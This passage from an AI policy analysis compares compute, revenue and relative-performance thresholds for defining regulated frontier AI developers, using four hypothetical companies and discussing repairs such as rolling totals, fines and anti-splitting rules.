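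Critics of broad coverage worry about the burden on regulators as well as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that covering too many developers draws officials away from the most serious risks, and governments have few technical experts. Kumar and Manning expect about 165 models to exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. If the AI Office's safety unit still had about 40 people, each would have about four models to watch. Overworked officials could easily miss a dangerous model that the rules already covered.

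Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may do poor work if demand for audits grows too fast, and that small startups may give up on a product if they can't manage even a light audit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that thresholds based on company size can cover large firms from other industries that are only exploring AI.

Whether to cover a developer by default depends on how burdensome the duty is. Let *q* be the chance that the developer belongs in the regulated group, *M* the loss from leaving it out if it belongs, and *B* the loss from covering it if it doesn't. Covering it is the better choice if *q* > *B* / (*B* + *M*), by the same reasoning as for a leader deciding whether to delay.

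Suppose a basic report costs $100,000, and going without a needed report costs society a net $10 million on average. Lawmakers should then require the report even if there is only a 1% chance that the developer belongs in the frontier group. If the duty is a delay that costs $500 million and, when needed, saves society a net $1 billion on average, they should require it only if that chance is at least a third. If the delay would save a net $50 billion, the threshold falls to about 1%. People who disagree about imposing heavy duties under doubt may therefore be disagreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be. For light duties, the case for covering developers whose status is uncertain is strong on almost any view.

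Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official could therefore release harmless developers from their duties, but only Congress could extend those duties to a dangerous developer below the thresholds.

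### Four developers under five rules

Suppose lawmakers want to impose special duties on every developer whose best model, released or internal, scores within 10 points of the world's best on a shared test. Four hypothetical developers have each promised to delay if they lead every rival by at least 5 points.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of its best model | 90 | 78 | 81 | 84 |
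| What it believes | A rival has 95 | The best rival has 72 | The truth | The truth |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 9.6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue | $9 billion | $800 million | $200 million | $30 million |

None of these models is on sale yet, and the best product on the market scores 72. Alder leads, but it has heard an exaggerated rumour about Dune. Birch judges its rivals by their products and thinks it leads. Cedar trained its model partly on the outputs of a rival's product and kept the training just under 10^26 operations. Dune, which is funded by investors, will never release its best model.

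All four answer honestly in the table below. In the last row, a regulator tests released models and names the developers that have duties.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative definition (within 10 points of the best) | Covered | Covered needlessly | Covered | Covered |
| Compute above 10^26 | Covered | Covered needlessly | Missed | Covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Covered needlessly | Missed | Missed |
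| Delay by a self-declared leader | Should delay but doesn't | Delays needlessly | Rightly carries on | Rightly carries on |
| Outside designation | Covered | Rightly left out | Covered | Missed |

The relative definition works well here because its 10-point margin keeps Alder covered despite Alder's mistake. If the rule required a developer to match the best model, Alder would wrongly exclude itself. Birch is 12 points behind, outside the margin, but accepts duties it doesn't owe. An honest developer is more likely to make Birch's mistake than Alder's, because a developer that can't see its rivals' internal models will overrate itself. Birch's mistake also does less harm under a coverage rule. But this result depends on developers being honest. Cedar could choose a different test on which it did badly, and an outsider would struggle to prove bad faith.

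The compute threshold catches Birch, which used a lot of compute to build a mediocre model, and misses Cedar. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats Cedar's kind of reuse as a legal loophole. The revenue threshold misses Cedar because it is small and Dune because it has few customers, but it catches Birch, which has plenty of customers and money.

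The promise to delay fails for both developers that misjudged their rank. Alder goes ahead when it could have waited, and Birch waits even though three better models exist. The rule has no other provision for detecting either mistake.

Designation works for the three developers that release their models, although the regulator finds Cedar only after the release. It misses Dune because nobody has told the regulator about the internal model. Designation also gives developers little guidance unless the regulator publishes its criteria. The advocacy group ARI, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

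The rules miss different developers. Of Cedar and Dune, the compute threshold catches only Dune, and designation catches only Cedar. This is more useful to know than each rule's number of failures, which is a poor basis for ranking the rules because a different set of four developers would give different totals.

### Which mistakes each repair addresses

| Repair | Honest error | Deliberate misstatement | Has anyone tried it? |
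|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed floor or a relative test, with either one enough | Helps | Helps | Yes, in the EU AI Act |
| Coverage when status is uncertain | Helps | Helps somewhat | Yes, for chemicals in the United States |
| A delay before status can be lost | Helps | Helps somewhat | Yes, for models the EU designates |
| Status based on totals or averages over time | Helps a little | Helps against tricks of timing | Yes, for online platforms in the EU |
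| A confidential check of rank | Helps | Helps very little | Apparently not |
| Penalties for unreasonable self-classification | May cause overclaiming | Helps | Only indirectly, in California |
| Rules against splitting a company | Does nothing | Helps | Yes, in several areas of American law |

### A fixed floor combined with a relative test

Whether lawmakers join two tests with "or" or "and" changes which models a law covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates this with two versions of California's vetoed SB 1047. The early version covered models that met either its compute test or its performance test, which reduced the risk of missing efficient models. In the final version, a model had to meet both a compute test and a cost test, which helped exclude cheap models.

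If meeting either the compute threshold or the relative definition is enough, all four invented developers have duties, and only Birch has them needlessly. If a developer has to meet both, Cedar has no duties, and Alder and Dune could avoid theirs by denying that their models were near the best. The "or" rule protects better against both honest mistakes and dishonest claims, because a developer avoids duties only if it meets neither test.

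Toner and Fist describe a related choice between a narrow definition, with extra criteria that bring in more models, and a broad one, with exemptions that companies can earn. They compare the broad version to the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which exposes many companies to copyright liability but protects those that respond properly to complaints. The EU's rebuttable presumption also starts with a broad definition.

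Lawmakers could also adjust the compute count for models like Cedar's. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for up to about a tenfold reduction in compute when a developer reuses a model. Cedar's count would then rise from 9.6 × 10^25 to as much as 9.6 × 10^26, and even doubling it would put it over the threshold. However, the adjustment could also bring in distilled models trained with little more than 10^25 operations, many of which are probably harmless.

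New York briefly had a more direct solution. As signed in December 2025, the RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if distilling them cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The clause seems to have been dropped in March 2026, when an amendment adopted California's definitions. The amendment also defined large frontier developers by revenue instead of compute, which reduced their number, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

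Any relative test needs regular updates, which are slow in the United States. An agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments, which can take several months to several years. Congress would also need to give the agency explicit power to update the test, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision means courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. American export controls on supercomputers used a speed threshold that officials had to revise repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure of speed itself became obsolete, and the controls did little for several years.

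### Coverage when status is uncertain

American chemicals law regulates unfamiliar substances by default. The Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that companies make or have made in the country. Any substance not on the list counts as new, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a similar rule for AI, under which a model would count as frontier until regulators understood its abilities and risks. Anthropic once applied a comparable default to its own capability thresholds but later reversed the burden of proof.

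This would work well for honest developers that don't know their rank, because they wouldn't need to know it. But developers would have to wait for a regulator to study each new model. The quick exemptions that Brundage and colleagues suggest would help only if the regulator had enough experts.

An intermediate band with lighter duties would be less burdensome. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes industries that use two thresholds instead of one. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In such systems, companies must usually reduce risks between the two thresholds as far as is reasonably practicable.

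An AI law could similarly require any developer that trains a model with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations to file its compute calculation and say whether it had reused another model. Cedar would have to file, and the regulator could then decide whether to test its model. The lower limit shouldn't be too low. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^24 as the most cautious option but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens.

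### Rolling totals and delayed exits

The FRONTIER Act would classify a developer above 10^26 operations as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The developer would have to check whether it meets this test on the first day of every month, so it couldn't gain much by moving a payment from December to January, as it could under a yearly test.

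Dune's revenue of $30 million a year adds up to $90 million over three years, which is above the minimum, so it would qualify if it had also spent enough. California's $500 million threshold, however, would leave it in the lower tier.

The rolling total also delays a developer's exit. Suppose a developer with enough revenue spends $100 million in every month of 2026 and then stops. It reaches the $1 billion total on November 1, 2026. It keeps its status for 27 months after it stops spending, until April 1, 2029, when only nine months of that spending are left in the window. It would still have the basic duties after that, because the bill applies them to any company that has ever trained a frontier model.

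A delay before a developer's duties end is more useful under a relative definition, where a rival's new release can end them immediately. The EU already has such a delay for models that the European Commission designates, since their developers must wait six months to ask for reassessment. The drawback is a longer list of regulated models, including some that no longer need regulating.

Averaging works much better for financial measures than for measures of a model's ability. If a developer's best model scores 60 for eleven months and its next one scores 90, the twelve-month average is only 62.5. A regulator relying on that average would miss the most important change of the year. The regulator could instead use the latest score to decide when a developer's duties begin and the average to decide when they end.

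### A confidential answer about rank

Alder and Birch both need information that their rivals won't publish. A third party could collect test results from all four developers in confidence and tell each one where it stands. The closest existing proposal is the audit system of Brundage and colleagues, though they designed it to check companies' safety and security claims. Their auditors would see sensitive records under strict conditions, such as reading them on the company's premises under a nondisclosure agreement.

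The third party could tell each developer only whether it leads every rival by at least 5 points, rather than reveal a full ranking. Alder would hear yes, and its promise to delay would apply. It would also learn that no rival scores above 85. Birch would hear no and learn only that some rival scores more than 73. Withholding the scores matters because developers that know exactly how close their rivals are may cut back on safety, as the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests. But even a "no" might make Birch hurry.

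The check does little against a developer that wants to deceive. Dune could submit an older model, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors can't yet rule out serious deception. Still, a developer that has received an accurate answer can no longer claim it didn't know.

### Penalties for unreasonable self-classification

The FRONTIER Act would fine a large developer $10,000 for each day it operates a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, or $3.65 million for a full year. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine for that year is $365,000, far less than the $4 million that the smaller company in the earlier example saved by denying its status.

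The bill's other fines are much larger. A developer that fails to publish a required safety framework could owe up to $1 million, and each further day counts as a separate violation, so the maximum reaches $100 million after 100 days. At the same 10% chance of detection, the expected fine could reach $10 million, and the company would do better to comply. The Commerce Department would also publish a list of the large developers that had filed, so rivals and journalists could ask why a company was missing.

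Heavy fines can also frighten honest developers into accepting duties they don't owe. The bill excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but only in the reports that developers publish about their models. Lawmakers could extend this protection to a developer's judgement of its own status, provided the developer wrote down its calculation beforehand and kept the records. Fines would then fall mainly on developers that never checked or that ignored their own figures.

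The records should show how the developer reached its estimate as well as the result. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that its risk is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company an incentive to produce a low estimate.

### Rules against splitting or restructuring

Suppose a group runs three sister companies that each spend $400 million on AI. Each is below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, but the bill adds affiliates together, so the group's total is $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several older American rules that also deal with splitting a business into separate companies to avoid legal obligations. Courts can ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners, or pool the assets and debts of related companies in bankruptcy. Labour law can treat related firms as one employer, and banking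 regulators look at who controls a firm.

These rules do nothing about a developer that changes how it trains its models rather than how its company is structured. Pistillo and Villalobos describe model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch. A model that would otherwise take 1.5 × 10^26 operations might then take between 3.6 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, and most of that range is below the American threshold. They recommend that regulators allow for the saving, but warn that such estimates come from experiments not designed to measure it.

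Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that catching such manoeuvres would require regulators to investigate how companies train their models, at considerable expense and without a matching gain in safety. States could also count compute differently, so the same model might be covered in one state but not another.
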